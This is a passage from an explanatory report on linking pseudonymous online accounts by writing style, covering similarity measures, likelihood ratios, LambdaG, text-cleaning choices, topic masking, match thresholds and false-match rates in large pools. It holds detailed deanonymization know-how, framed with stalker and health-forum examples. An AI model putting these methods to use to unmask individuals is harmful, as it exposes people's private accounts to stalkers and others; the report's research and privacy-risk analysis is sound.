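How words are weighted may matter more than the distance formula. Pronin and Kazartsev divided word rates by their standard deviations, rescaled them to add up to 1 and then compared them using Jensen-Shannon divergence. This method matched or beat Burrows's Delta. They describe raw frequencies as generally ineffective for attribution. They got their best results with the 500 to 2,000 most frequent words, and concluded that words of medium frequency provide much of the evidence. They also warn that every text in the collection affects the standard deviations, so adding or removing other people's writing can change how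 similar two authors appear.

None of these distances shows whether the nearest candidate is the right one. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* converts Delta values into probabilities by calculating e^(−*c*Δ) for each candidate, where *c* is a constant, and dividing by the total for all candidates. With *c* = 1 and only B and C as candidates for A, B gets 85%. If B is removed, C gets 100%, although it is no more like A than before. The conversion therefore suits only closed-set problems.

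### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much better one account's profile explains a text than other people's profiles do:

LR = Pr(text | this account) / Pr(text | other people)

A's ten words have a probability of about 14 in a million under B's smoothed profile and 0.64 in a million under the community average, a ratio of about 22. For C, the ratio to the community average is about 1 to 12,600. The odds that A and B have the same owner also depend on how likely a match was before the texts were compared, so a ratio of 22 does not mean that those odds are 22 to 1.

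Nini and colleagues' LambdaG method calculates such a ratio for each word in its context. The top of the ratio measures similarity to the known author, and the bottom measures how typical the wording is of people in general. The method averages the ratio's logarithm over its models of other people's writing, then adds up the results for the whole text. On twelve collections, with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, LambdaG was the most accurate of eight methods on seven and second on four. Its accuracy ranged from 70.5% on news articles to 95.5% on chat logs.

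The result depends partly on whose texts are used for comparison. The impostors method, another verification technique, repeatedly checks whether a disputed text is closer to the candidate's writing than to texts by other people, the "impostors", using a different random selection of features each time. Nini and colleagues cite a test by Halvani in which the method was 92% accurate on chat logs when the impostors' texts were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74% with blogs and to 54%, barely better than chance, with business emails or academic articles. LambdaG also lost accuracy with badly matched comparison texts, though less than Nini and colleagues had expected. Someone comparing forum accounts should therefore probably use other members' posts from the same forums as comparison texts.

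Raw likelihood ratios usually overstate the evidence, because the calculation treats every word as independent. If A had written the same ten words twice, the ratio for B would rise from 22 to about 467, although the repetition adds little new evidence. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* describes this effect in LambdaG. A properly scaled log ratio of 4 would mean that the text is 10,000 times as probable if the candidate wrote it as if someone else did. Many of LambdaG's raw scores are between 50 and 100, and the highest is above 3,300. An imitator can exploit the same weakness. The paper mentions a man who impersonated his wife and copied her fondness for semicolons, but he used even more of them than she did, and each extra one would have raised the score.

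The usual remedy is calibration. The analyst collects scores for pairs of texts whose authorship is known, then fits a formula that shifts and rescales the scores to reflect how often same-author and different-author pairs receive each one. Nini and colleagues tested this using a standard measure of error, on which lower is better and 1 means the method gives no useful information. Across the twelve collections, calibration reduced LambdaG's error from between 1.6 and 18.0 to between 0.25 and 0.89.

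Calibration needs suitable example texts, which can be hard to find, so *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation* tests a simpler correction. It multiplies the raw score by the share of the text made up of words that appear only once, which shrinks the scores of repetitive texts the most. This correction beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests. For a single disputed text, neither correction normally changes which candidate comes first, but both matter when someone has to decide whether that candidate is a close enough match.

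### Matching Twitter accounts to Facebook accounts

Vosoughi and colleagues compared four measures on real Twitter and Facebook accounts. They found people whose public profiles on Google Plus, a social network that has since closed, linked to an account on each site. They then collected the text and time of each public post between February 2014 and February 2015, without names, locations or other profile details. They kept the 5,612 people with at least 20 posts on each site, who averaged 1,535 tweets and 155 Facebook posts each. For each account, they used each measure to rank all 5,612 accounts on the other site by similarity.

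Two of the measures were KL divergence and perplexity, each added up in both directions, and the third was cosine similarity with TF-IDF. The fourth was new, and they called it the confusion model. It starts by imagining all the posts as one long string of words with the authors' names removed. Someone picks a word at random and guesses who wrote it, with frequent users of that word being the likelier guesses. Two accounts are similar if the guesser would often confuse one with the other. The probability of that confusion is:

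*S* = Σ *p*(*w*) × *p*(*U*₁ | *w*) × *p*(*U*₂ | *w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the word's share of all the text, and *p*(*U*₁ | *w*) is the probability that user *U*₁ wrote a given occurrence of it. People who write more are likelier guesses for almost any word, so Vosoughi and colleagues correct for this by dividing by each user's share of the text. With that correction, Bayes' rule turns the formula into:

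*S* = Σ *p*(*w* | *U*₁) × *p*(*w* | *U*₂) / *p*(*w*)

For each word, the measure multiplies the two accounts' rates and divides by everybody's rate. The final score is *S* × log *S*, which comes from mutual information, a measure of how strongly two things are associated.

Using the community averages as *p*(*w*) in the four-word example gives an *S* of 1.67 for A and B and 0.49 for A and C. An account that wrote exactly like the average would score 1 with any other account, so B resembles A more than an average account does, and C resembles A less.

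The table shows how often each measure ranked the right account first. It also gives the average position of the right account when the measures used words alone.

| Measure | Words: right account first | Words: average rank | Posting times: right account first | Both: right account first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.02% | 2,806 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 1,498 | 3% | 11% |
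| KL divergence | 8% | 2,029 | 2% | 11% |
| TF-IDF | 21% | 999 | 7% | 26% |
| Confusion model | 27% | 859 | 10% | 31% |

Vosoughi and colleagues represented posting times as 74 extra words, one for each month, day of the month, day of the week and hour. The time of a post made at 2 a.m. on Friday 5 August became four of these words. Timing was much weaker evidence than language, but adding it improved every measure, so it must have contained some information that the language did not.

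The best method ranked the true account first for 31% of people and placed it in the top 281, or 5% of the pool, for 69%. A list that long is of little use for identifying one person, but it could save a lot of work for an investigator who has other evidence.

In a smaller test, three paid judges and the best method each matched 100 accounts, choosing from ten candidates for each. The judges were right 49%, 63% and 69% of the time, and the method 86%. The judges could look through the accounts as much as they liked, so they probably had more information than the method, but they may not have spent long on each one.

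These people had all publicly linked their own accounts, so they had little reason to write differently on the two sites. Some may also have posted the same text on both, which would make matching easier. Every account in the pool had a match belonging to the same person, so the results don't show how often the method would falsely link someone who had no second account.

### Why comparison with everyone else helped

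Vosoughi and colleagues attribute the poor results of KL divergence and perplexity partly to very common words such as "the", whose frequencies strongly affect both measures. They also note that people use Twitter and Facebook for different purposes, so one person's posts on the two sites probably differ in subject. In a direct comparison, all such differences make a match look less likely.

The confusion model is much less sensitive to common words. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of everyone's text. If one account uses it at 6% and the other at 4%, instead of 5% each, *S* falls by only 0.002. A word that makes up 0.01% of everyone's text but 0.1% of each account's text adds 0.01 to *S*, five times the size of that drop. TF-IDF has a similar effect.

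Two accounts written in a style close to the average user's will have similar profiles, but so will thousands of others, so the similarity is weak evidence that the same person wrote both. Direct measures compare only the two profiles, so they cannot distinguish such a match from one based on unusual habits. Likelihood ratios make the difference explicit by accounting for how common the shared habits are among other users.

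TF-IDF had no clear advantage over plain word frequencies in the 2016 Reddit comparison by Backes and colleagues. Switching between Jensen-Shannon divergence and cosine similarity changed the scores, and therefore the best cut-off, but not precision or recall.

They did not explain the difference from the Twitter and Facebook results, but their methods suggest possible reasons. They had already deleted stop words, the very frequent words that TF-IDF would have down-weighted, so the weighting had less effect. They also used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which limits the effect of a word that appears in only one account. KL divergence has no such limit, and the Twitter accounts in Vosoughi and colleagues' study had about ten times as many posts as the Facebook accounts, so many words must have appeared in only one of the two accounts being compared. Some of KL divergence's poor performance may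 therefore come from smoothing and unequal lengths rather than from the lack of comparison with other people.

The material was also easier to compare. The Reddit profiles were all fairly long and came from one site, and the main example matched people between two news forums. Subjects and style probably changed less in this material than between Twitter and Facebook.

Neither study tested Delta or changed the measure while keeping the smoothing and stop words the same, so it is hard to say how much of the threefold improvement came from the comparison with everyone else. An analyst has the most reason to use a measure that includes that comparison when keeping the common words or comparing accounts from very different places.

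## How cleaning the text changes which accounts are linked

Analysts can change a text in many ways before counting anything, and deleting stop words is only one of them. Each change removes some evidence about the writer along with the clutter. Lower-casing, for example, merges "Great" with "great", which makes a short profile less sparse but also hides a writer's habit of never using capitals.

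### Six steps and a stop list

For their 2015 study of Reddit, Backes and colleagues cleaned the comments in six steps:

1. Convert everything to lower case.
2. Remove Reddit's formatting. The marks for italics, lists and tables go, but the words inside them stay. Code snippets and quotations from other comments go completely.
3. Remove stacked accents, which some users pile on a letter for effect. Most ordinary accented letters survive.
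4. Cut each web address to its host name, the part that identifies the site.
5. Remove punctuation, except inside web addresses and in 153 listed emoticons.
6. Shorten any run of a repeated character to three, so that "coooool" becomes "coool".

They then deleted 597 stop words. For example, the six steps would turn the invented comment "SOOOOO much better!!! I reckon it's worth it :)" into "sooo much better i reckon it s worth it :)", and deleting the stop words would probably leave something like "sooo reckon worth :)".

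The limit of three repeated letters is a compromise. It keeps "coool" separate from "cool", because the stretched form expresses something extra, but ignores any further repeats. In *POSNoise*, a study of how topic affects authorship methods, Halvani and Graner (2020) discarded any line of their chat logs that contained a stretched word. Backes and colleagues kept emoticons because people use them much like words, and each person tends to have a few favourites.

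Shortening web addresses to their host names is another compromise. People rarely post the same full address twice, so the host name better reflects their habits. However, two accounts that promote the same obscure video channel then look like any other two accounts that link to YouTube. A link to a personal website loses less information because its host name is distinctive. The rule also treats YouTube's main address and its short sharing address as different tokens. Both were among the twenty most common tokens in TipOfMyTongue, a subreddit where people ask for help remembering the name of a song or film.

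The stop list probably has a larger effect than any of the six steps. Almost everyone uses stop words, so Backes and colleagues argue that these words carry little information, but people differ in how often they use them, as Hamilton and Madison did with "upon". The list also included single letters such as "t" and "s", which are left over when removing apostrophes splits "don't" and "it's".

After stop words were removed, the most common words on Reddit as a whole were "people", "time" and "good". In the subreddit for the TV series *Lost*, the top ten included "island" and the character names "Locke", "Jacob" and "Jack". A profile built from cleaned text in that subreddit therefore reflects the programme as much as the person, and would be a poor guide to how the same person writes about an illness.

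### Quotations and other copied text

The fourth most common token in the cleaned Reddit data was "gt", with 2,444,240 occurrences, or about one for every 16 comments. It is probably left over from "&gt;", the code for the ">" sign that Reddit users put in front of a quotation, after the punctuation was deleted. Leitner (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Idiosyncratic Phrases as Features for Authorship Attribution*, prints a sample of raw Reddit text in which quotations are marked with this code. The code for "<" would leave "lt", which is not in the top twenty, and this fits the explanation because quotations use only ">".

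If this inference is right, the cleaning may have missed many quotations, because a program that looks for ">" does not recognise "&gt;". The quoted words would then count towards the profile of the person who quoted them, and two people who often argue with each other would look more alike than they are. But quoting a lot is also a habit, so "gt" might have helped to link some people's profiles by accident. Leitner's own cleaning tool carries a similar risk, because in the sample output it strips the quotation mark but keeps the quoted word.

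Repeated text can also produce very high similarity scores. In Backes and colleagues' data, the average similarity between profiles in different subreddits was 0.40 and the maximum was 1. The maximum came from a spambot that had repeatedly posted exactly the same comment in two subreddits. The two profiles belonged to the same account, but two strangers who each posted only the same advertisement would also score 1. Leitner removed obvious bots and marked the accounts of moderators, who often paste a standard explanation when they delete a post.

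Researchers also remove some text because it makes the test too easy. Nini and colleagues deleted greetings, sign-offs and signatures from a collection of emails, since a signature can identify the author without any analysis of style. Someone trying to link real accounts has no reason to ignore a signature, so a test on cleaned text measures how much the writing style reveals, which may be less than the whole account reveals.

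Two sites may need different cleaning to produce comparable text. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* makes this point about disputed texts and the examples analysts use for calibration, which often come from different sources. If "gt" remains in the text from only one of two forums, the token separates accounts by forum, even accounts with the same owner.

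### Matching Yelp and Flickr accounts to Twitter

In *Exploiting Innocuous Activity for Correlating Users Across Sites* (2013), Goga, Lei and colleagues tested ways of cleaning text from accounts on Yelp (business reviews), Flickr (photo sharing) and Twitter. To find people with accounts on more than one site, they ran 10 million email addresses from an earlier study of spam through the sites' friend-finding features. Dropping accounts with no posts or no location information left 13,629 people with Twitter and Flickr accounts and 1,889 with Twitter and Yelp accounts.

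They then limited the search to five urban areas. The table shows how many people in each area had a known match and how many Twitter accounts were in the candidate pool.

| Area | Flickr users with a known Twitter account | Yelp users with a known Twitter account | Twitter accounts in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 474 | 160 | 75,747 |
| San Diego | 152 | 45 | 35,068 |
| New York | 427 | 106 | 89,219 |
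| Chicago | 236 | 50 | 54,774 |
| Los Angeles | 284 | 117 | 77,402 |

For the language comparison, Goga and colleagues left out retweets and tweets that shared links, because the text of a shared link is usually the headline of an article. They also deleted every word that did not appear on both sites being compared. Of roughly 40 million distinct tokens on Twitter, only about 200,000 also appeared on Yelp and Flickr.

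Goga and colleagues got their best results when they also ignored case, removed punctuation and deleted the 1,000 most common words, but they did not report how much each change helped. Longer n-grams did no better than single words. They suggest this is because the cleaning had already removed the words that hold phrases together, and because many tweets were little more than strings of keywords. Phrases may still be useful in uncleaned text, since a habit such as writing "it is known that" cannot show up once most of those words have been deleted.

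Goga and colleagues' finding about punctuation seems to contradict Grieve's test on newspaper columnists, where adding punctuation marks to a profile made it more accurate. This is probably because the two studies counted punctuation differently. Grieve counted the marks as separate features, while Goga and colleagues' tokens could include the punctuation attached to a word, so "great", "great!" and "Great," were three different entries. Cleaning reduced the average number of distinct tokens per account by 70% on Yelp, from 730 to 218, but by only 28% on Twitter and 7% on Flickr. Without cleaning, a Yelp reviewer's vocabulary would have looked very different from the same person's vocabulary on Twitter, largely because of commas and capital letters. Separating the marks from the words and counting both might have worked even better.

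Even with the best cleaning, language was weak evidence for linking accounts. The next table shows the share of true matches in San Francisco that could be found with each kind of evidence at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Evidence | Flickr to Twitter | Yelp to Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 10% | 6% |
| Posting times | 13% | not tested |
| Usernames | 77% | 7% |
| Location | 60% | 44% |
| Location and language | 60% | 42% |
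| Location and posting times | 70% | not tested |

In a pool of about 75,000 accounts, a false positive rate of 1% wrongly matches each person with about 750 accounts. A recall of 10% therefore means that for one Flickr user in ten, the right Twitter account was in a list of about 750. Adding language to location did not improve the results at this rate. At false positive rates above 10%, it raised recall by up to 10%, but those lists contain thousands of accounts.

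Location worked so well partly because everyone in the test had shared location data. On Yelp, it came from the addresses of the businesses people reviewed, and on Flickr and Twitter from tags attached to posts. At the time, only about 1% of tweets had such a tag. Posting times mostly linked accounts through apps that sent the same photograph to Flickr and Twitter at once. Few people used these apps, but everyone with more than four such simultaneous posts was matched correctly.

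### Keeping the words that others delete

Two search tools for Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, take almost the opposite approach and keep only the most common features. The first, which costco (2022) presented in *Show HN*, listed the accounts whose writing was most similar to a given user's. For each length from one to three, it counted the 200 most common word sequences and the 200 most common character sequences, 1,200 features in total. It then compared accounts by cosine similarity.

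The second tool, by antirez, used z-scores for about 350 common words. An earlier version used the 10,000 most common words on Hacker News, which included "Redis", the name of the database software he works on. When antirez searched for accounts similar to his own, that version kept returning people who also wrote about Redis. With a shorter list, the tool began to find people with a similar style instead. The papers he read recommended 150 to 500 words.

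The evidence for both tools is informal. The tools are also not independent, because antirez chose the number of words partly by trying to reproduce the first tool's results for one well-known account. He also split several users' comments in two and searched for one half using the other. This worked very well for most of them, and the other half was often the top result. But both halves came from the same site and probably covered the same subjects, so the test was much easier than linking a Yelp account to a Twitter account.

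Users' reports on the first tool were mixed. One person said it had found all of their roughly ten old accounts, along with many false positives. Another, who had four accounts, reported that a search for any one of them put the other three in second, third and fourth place. But someone with no other accounts got a list of 20 names, 19 of them in bold. Some users had taken bold as a sign of a reliable match. costco replied to such complaints that false positives become a bigger problem as the number of possible authors grows. antirez warns that most of the accounts his tool returns belong to other people with a similar style.

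Common words can reflect a writer's first language as well as individual style, so strangers who share a first language can look alike even when their profiles contain no topic words. antirez found that his tool was good at distinguishing native English speakers from others. One Russian speaker reported that costco's tool had grouped him with other Russian speakers, perhaps because of missing articles ("a" and "the").

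Studies disagree about which words to keep partly because they use different similarity measures. Goga and colleagues scored a candidate by adding up the probabilities that its profile gave to the words in the other account. Very common words would dominate such a score, so deleting them lets the other words affect it more. The z-scores in antirez's tool put common words on the same scale as the rest, so he could keep them. Pronin and Kazartsev, who also rescaled their word rates, got their best results from lists that included many of the words Goga and colleagues deleted. Removing the same stop words may therefore improve results with one measure and worsen them with another.

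### Topic words help and mislead

The other part of the disagreement is about what topic words are evidence of. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, 200 of which discuss beekeeping, and an analyst is searching it for the second account of someone who writes about bees elsewhere. If the person also mentions bees in the forum, topic words narrow the search from 10,000 accounts to 200. That helps a great deal, but topic words alone may not be enough to identify the right account among the 200. If the person never mentions bees in the forum, matching on topic words ranks all 200 beekeeping accounts above the right one.

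One participant in the Hacker News thread objected that cosine similarity mixes an author's vocabulary with the author's topics. This participant had been grouped with a stranger, probably because the two wrote about similar things. Another replied that a person's second account is likely to cover the same topics as the first, so topic words produce more false positives but also make the real duplicates more likely to appear in the list.

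The reply is reasonable for people who opened a second account on the same site because they had forgotten a password or wanted a fresh start, but it is less convincing for people who use separate accounts to keep subjects apart. The laboratory worker has good reason not to mention centrifuges in the bipolar forum, so topic words would lead an analyst from the work account to other people who work with centrifuges. Topic words are more dangerous to someone who mentions an unusual hobby in both places, especially if the analyst also compares writing style among the few people who share that hobby.

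Even features chosen to reflect style depend partly on topic. Leitner compared Reddit users by phrases of two to five words, hoping to capture unconscious favourites such as "that being said". Average F1 scores were 0.92 to 0.96 when the known and unknown comments came from the same subreddit, but 0.73 to 0.82 when they came from different ones. Some of the phrases probably reflected the subject under discussion. People may also write differently in different forums, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

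### Masking topic words

Masking hides topic words but leaves their positions visible. Stamatatos replaced every word outside a list of the most common English words with an asterisk, and every number with a hash sign, a method Halvani and Graner call text distortion. Unlike plain deletion, this preserves the punctuation and the order of the remaining words, so an analyst can still see, for example, that someone often puts a comma before "but".

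The analyst has to decide how many words to leave visible, because a short list hides many style words and a long one lets topic words through. Halvani and Graner sorted the list into style words and topic words and found that style words outnumbered topic words by the most when the list had 170 words.

Their own method, POSNoise, chooses words by their grammatical role instead of their frequency. It keeps function words, contractions, general verbs such as "get" and "make", and linking phrases such as "in contrast". It replaces most other words with a symbol for their part of speech, such as # for a noun, Ø for a verb and @ for an adjective. It also keeps punctuation, written-out numbers and interjections such as "hmm", which can be very personal. Here is one of their examples:

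| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Like before, further improvements to this section are welcome. |
| POSNoise | `Like before, further # to this # are @.` |
| Text distortion | `Like *, * * to this * are *.` |

Halvani and Graner tested both kinds of masking with six verification methods on seven collections of texts. When text distortion left 170 words visible, POSNoise was more accurate in 34 of the 42 comparisons, by up to 10 percentage points. The next table gives the average accuracy of the six methods on three of the collections. In each collection, half of the pairs had the same author, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

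| Masking | Reddit posts on unrelated topics | News articles on related topics | Chat logs on related topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 78% | 89% |
| POSNoise | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Text distortion, 170 words visible | 75% | 72% | 85% |
| Text distortion, 1,000 words visible | 78% | 77% | 87% |

On Reddit, POSNoise hid most of the content without lowering average accuracy. Every comparison there used posts from subreddits on unrelated topics, so the hidden words were probably of little use in identifying the author. Masking lowered accuracy in the other two collections. Journalists often write about the same subjects for years, so topic words can help link their texts. Masking removes useful evidence for someone who wants to link accounts by any means, but an expert witness who has to show that two texts share a style is better off without that evidence.

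Leaving more words visible made text distortion more accurate, but it also made the topics easier to recognise. Halvani and Graner checked this by training a separate program to identify the topic of news stories and online questions from the masked text. The program was up to about 35% more accurate with unmasked text than with POSNoise. Masking reduces the influence of topic but cannot remove it completely. Even with only function words visible, the program identified the right topic for 56%, 35% and 70% of the texts in three collections. Function words also vary with topic, since a story about a politician contains many uses of "he" or "she", and advice contains many uses of "you".

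### Modelling grammar with LambdaG

LambdaG combines masking with word order. Nini and colleagues mask the texts with POSNoise before they build its n-gram models, so the models describe an author's grammar and contain very little of the subject matter. The likelihood ratio then gives each word or label in a disputed text a score:

score = average of log(Pr(word | preceding words, author's model) / Pr(word | preceding words, comparison model))

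Suppose the author's model gives an adverb a probability of 0.20 after "enough to be". Three comparison models, built from other people's writing, give it 0.05, 0.04 and 0.10. The ratios are 4, 5 and 2, and their natural logarithms are 1.39, 1.61 and 0.69. The score is the average of these logarithms, 1.23. A word equally probable in all the models scores zero.

The result for a whole text is the sum of these scores, so an analyst can colour each word by its score and see which phrases contributed most. These phrases are often ordinary, such as "enough to be" followed by an adverb and a verb. Nini and colleagues argue that people store such sequences as habits, much as they store the movements of their handwriting, and that each person has a different set. They found enough of these sequences in texts of at most about 2,000 words to distinguish many authors. This supports the idea that grammar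 is personal, but it does not prove that the sequences correspond to anything in the mind.

Masking improved LambdaG's accuracy on all twelve collections. The gain was 7.7 percentage points for forum posts and 8.0 for film reviews, but only 0.9 for chat logs. It was smallest, at 0.5 points, for posts from question-and-answer sites, a collection Nini and colleagues built specifically to compare texts on different topics. The gain there should have been among the largest if masking helped mainly by preventing confusion between topics, so much of the benefit may instead come from the smaller vocabulary that masking leaves.

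The part-of-speech labels contributed little. When Nini and colleagues replaced them with plain asterisks, accuracy rose or fell by less than three points. This matters for languages that lack good software for labelling parts of speech, although Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG only on English.

Masking affected another method in the same study differently. LUAR, a neural network that compares writing styles, was right 81% of the time on unmasked news articles and 58% on masked ones. On the question-and-answer posts, its accuracy was higher with masked text (68%) than with unmasked text (61%), though still well below LambdaG's 87%. The comparison slightly favours unmasked text, because LUAR had learned from ordinary text before Nini and colleagues adapted it. Still, we would expect this reversal if topic words help when authors keep to the same subjects and mislead when they change subjects.

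### Choosing what to remove

Few studies change one cleaning step at a time. In the table below, the entries on case, punctuation, common words and masking are based on direct tests, and the others mostly on reasoning. The last row covers the minimum number of posts, which also determines whose accounts an analyst can find. antirez notes that many second accounts contain only a few comments, so a high minimum excludes many of the accounts that people most want to link.

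| Choice | What it removes | Effect on linking |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to lower case | Capitals used for emphasis, and the habit of not using them | Helps with short profiles and with sites that differ in formality; hurts if unusual capitals are one of the writer's few distinctive habits |
| Remove punctuation | Favourite marks and sentence rhythm | Helps if the marks would otherwise stay attached to words; hurts if the analyst could count them separately |
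| Remove emoticons | Personal favourites | Usually hurts in casual writing; may help if only one of the sites uses them |
| Shorten repeated letters | The exact length of a stretched word | Usually helps, provided that the stretched form stays distinct from the normal one |
| Cut web addresses to host names | The particular page or channel | Helps to show general linking habits; hurts if both accounts promote the same page on a large site |
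| Remove quotations and other copied text | Other people's words, and the habit of quoting | Usually helps, especially where users quote each other often |
| Remove code and formatting | Technical content and layout habits | Helps when the sites use different markup; may hurt between two programming forums |
| Delete stop words | Most function words and many habitual phrases | Can help measures that common words would dominate; hurts methods that rely on style, especially when the topics differ |
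| Keep only a few hundred common words | Most topic words and rare personal favourites | Helps when many strangers share the topic; hurts when the owner mentions a rare interest in both places |
| Mask topic words | Most of the subject matter, but not its position in the sentence | Helps LambdaG; makes little difference to other methods when topics are unrelated, and tends to hurt them when authors keep to their subjects |
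| Require a minimum number of posts | Throwaways and other small accounts | Makes the remaining links more reliable; misses every link that involves a small account |

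## Deciding when a close match counts as a link

As the illness-forum example showed, an account has a closest match even if its owner has no other account in the pool. If the owner does have another account there, it may rank below a stranger's because the owner writes differently in it. An analyst therefore needs a rule for when to claim a link. A method can rank candidates well and still be bad at deciding which matches are links. *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking* (2021) tests these abilities separately, first by having the method rank the candidates for each account and then by having it give a yes or no for each pair.

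### Setting a threshold

The simplest rule is to claim a link only if the similarity score reaches a set threshold. Suppose an analyst searches for second accounts belonging to eight people, six of whom have one in the pool. The table gives an invented result for each search.

| Person | Highest score | Who owns the top-ranked account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | The same person |
| 2 | 0.91 | The same person |
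| 3 | 0.88 | A stranger (person 3 has no account in the pool) |
| 4 | 0.86 | The same person |
| 5 | 0.79 | A stranger (person 5's own account ranks second) |
| 6 | 0.74 | The same person |
| 7 | 0.71 | A stranger (person 7 has no account in the pool) |
| 8 | 0.62 | The same person |

With a threshold of 0.90, the analyst claims two links and both are right, so precision is 100%. But six people have a second account, so recall is 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 gives four claims, three of them right, for a precision of 75% and a recall of 50%. At 0.70 there are seven claims, four of them right, so precision falls to 57% and recall rises to 67%.

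*Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of error, all of which occur here. At 0.85, the analyst makes a false acceptance by linking person 3, who has no account in the pool, to a stranger. Claiming no link for person 6, whose own account ranked first, is a false rejection. At 0.70, the analyst makes a misidentification by linking person 5 to a stranger when person 5's own account was in the pool.

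The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. A stalker with time to read forty accounts may prefer a low threshold, while a platform that automatically bans matching accounts needs a high one. Backes and colleagues (2016) assume that an attacker already has a small set of matching pairs, calculates precision and recall on them at different thresholds, and picks a compromise between the two. This works only if those pairs resemble the accounts the attacker will search for. The error rates are also averages, and the same threshold can produce more errors for some groups of people than for others.

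Scores close to the threshold are the least certain, because a small change in the text could reverse the decision. Erlygin and Zaytsev adapted a method from face recognition that also considers whether several candidates are almost equally close and how ambiguous the text is. They tested how well it identified wrong decisions, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On an authorship dataset, with a loose threshold that accepted half of the authors who were not in the pool, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.15 for a method that considered only text quality. An analyst could use such a measure to choose which matches to check by hand, but would still miss many errors.

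Even a match that scores well above the threshold may be wrong. Lermen and colleagues compared summaries of Reddit accounts and found the right account among the 15 closest in about 80% of searches. But pairs with very high similarity were not reliably correct, so the researchers needed a separate way to estimate their confidence in a match.

### False matches in a large pool

A false positive rate can be measured per pair of accounts or per search. Huang and colleagues measure it per pair, as did the Flickr-to-Twitter test in San Francisco, where a rate of 1% meant about 750 wrong matches in every search of 75,000 candidates. To return a wrong match in only 1% of searches of that size, a method would need a per-pair rate of about one in 7.5 million.

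Language alone had a recall of 10% in that test, so ten searches would produce about one right match and 7,500 wrong ones, a precision of 0.013%. Raising precision to 90% at the same recall would require a false positive rate of about one in 6.8 million.

Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, give the example of a much better method, which finds 90% of true matches and wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching pairs. Among 1,000 matching and 999,000 non-matching pairs, it returns 900 true matches and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is only 8%. They recommend reporting precision and recall, measured with a realistic proportion of non-matching pairs.

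Their own experiment shows that a small test can be misleading. They matched Twitter profiles to Facebook profiles using names, photos, locations and friends, but not writing. In the first test, they compared every Twitter profile with every Facebook profile for 850 people who had both. Several standard classifiers found about 90% of the true matches at 95% precision.

For the second test, they used Facebook's search function to find people with similar names, an average of 320 for each Twitter profile. The classifier that had done best in the first test now had a precision of 4.5%. Another still reached 95% precision, but its recall was only 15%. Retraining it on the harder examples raised recall to 19%. A random sample had contained few people with the same name, but across all of Facebook, 60% of the Twitter users shared their exact name with someone else.

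Writing habits probably cause the same problem. A test pool of randomly chosen Reddit users will contain few hospital laboratory workers of a similar age from the same region. A search of all of Reddit may include dozens, and some of them will write more like the laboratory worker than a random user does. Lermen and colleagues tested pools of up to 10,000 accounts and found that recall at a fixed precision fell by a roughly constant amount each time the pool became ten times larger.

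### What a short list changes

The same weak evidence can be persuasive when there are few candidates. The next table again uses a recall of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, and assumes the right account is among the candidates.

| Candidates | Expected right matches | Expected wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 0.1 | 750 | 0.013% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
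| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 53% |

At this threshold, the right account is ten times as likely as a stranger's to score high enough. A match therefore multiplies the odds that a candidate is the right account by ten, whatever the size of the pool. A candidate that started with a one in 75,000 chance still has only about a one in 7,500 chance after a match, while one that started at one in ten becomes slightly more likely than not to be the right account.

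A few details in the posts could narrow the candidates to a short list. If an account in the bipolar forum mentions night shifts in a hospital laboratory in a particular town, a colleague may need to choose among only ten people. Recall is still 10%, so the comparison will usually find no match, but a match would be much more informative than one from a search of the whole forum.

But the right person may not be on the list. The chance that at least one of ten strangers scores above the threshold is also about 10%, so a match is hardly any evidence that the list includes the right person. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, the precision for ten candidates falls from 53% to about 34%.

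The evidence used to draw up the list also has to be separate from the evidence in the word profiles. Suppose the analyst chose ten accounts because they all mentioned centrifuges. Counting "centrifuge" again in the profiles would raise the similarity scores without adding new evidence, and make the analyst too confident.

A searcher can also reverse the order, using writing to make the list and other evidence to confirm a match. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) compared writing styles among as many as 100,000 candidate authors. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post about the research, gives a baseline accuracy of 20% and describes how police could require a blog host to reveal when the top suspects logged in, then compare those times with the posts on the anonymous blog.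 A method whose first choice is usually wrong can therefore still be dangerous if the right account is near the top of the list and the searcher has access to such records.

### When there is no account to find

If some people have no second account in the pool, precision depends partly on how many of them the analyst searches for. Lermen and colleagues express this with the formula:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

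Here π is the share of people who have a match in the pool. TPR, the true positive rate, is recall. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of people with a match for whom the method returns the wrong account. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people without a match for whom the method returns any account.

Suppose a method has a recall of 40%, and both error rates are 2%. Its precision then depends on π as follows:

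| People with a match in the pool | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

The 2% row corresponds to the illness forum. For its 1,000 accounts, the method would claim about 28 links, 8 of them right, so most of the links would still identify the wrong person.

Lermen and colleagues report that when only one person in 10,000 has a match, their search with large language models still has a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision. By the formula, that requires a wrong answer for at most about one in a million people without a match. But they tested only 5,000 such people, so the method must have made no errors on any of them at that threshold. If its true error rate were one in 10,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no errors in 5,000 searches, and precision would be about 8% instead of 90%. The test shows that false matches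 were rare, but it was too small to establish 90% precision when so few people have a match.

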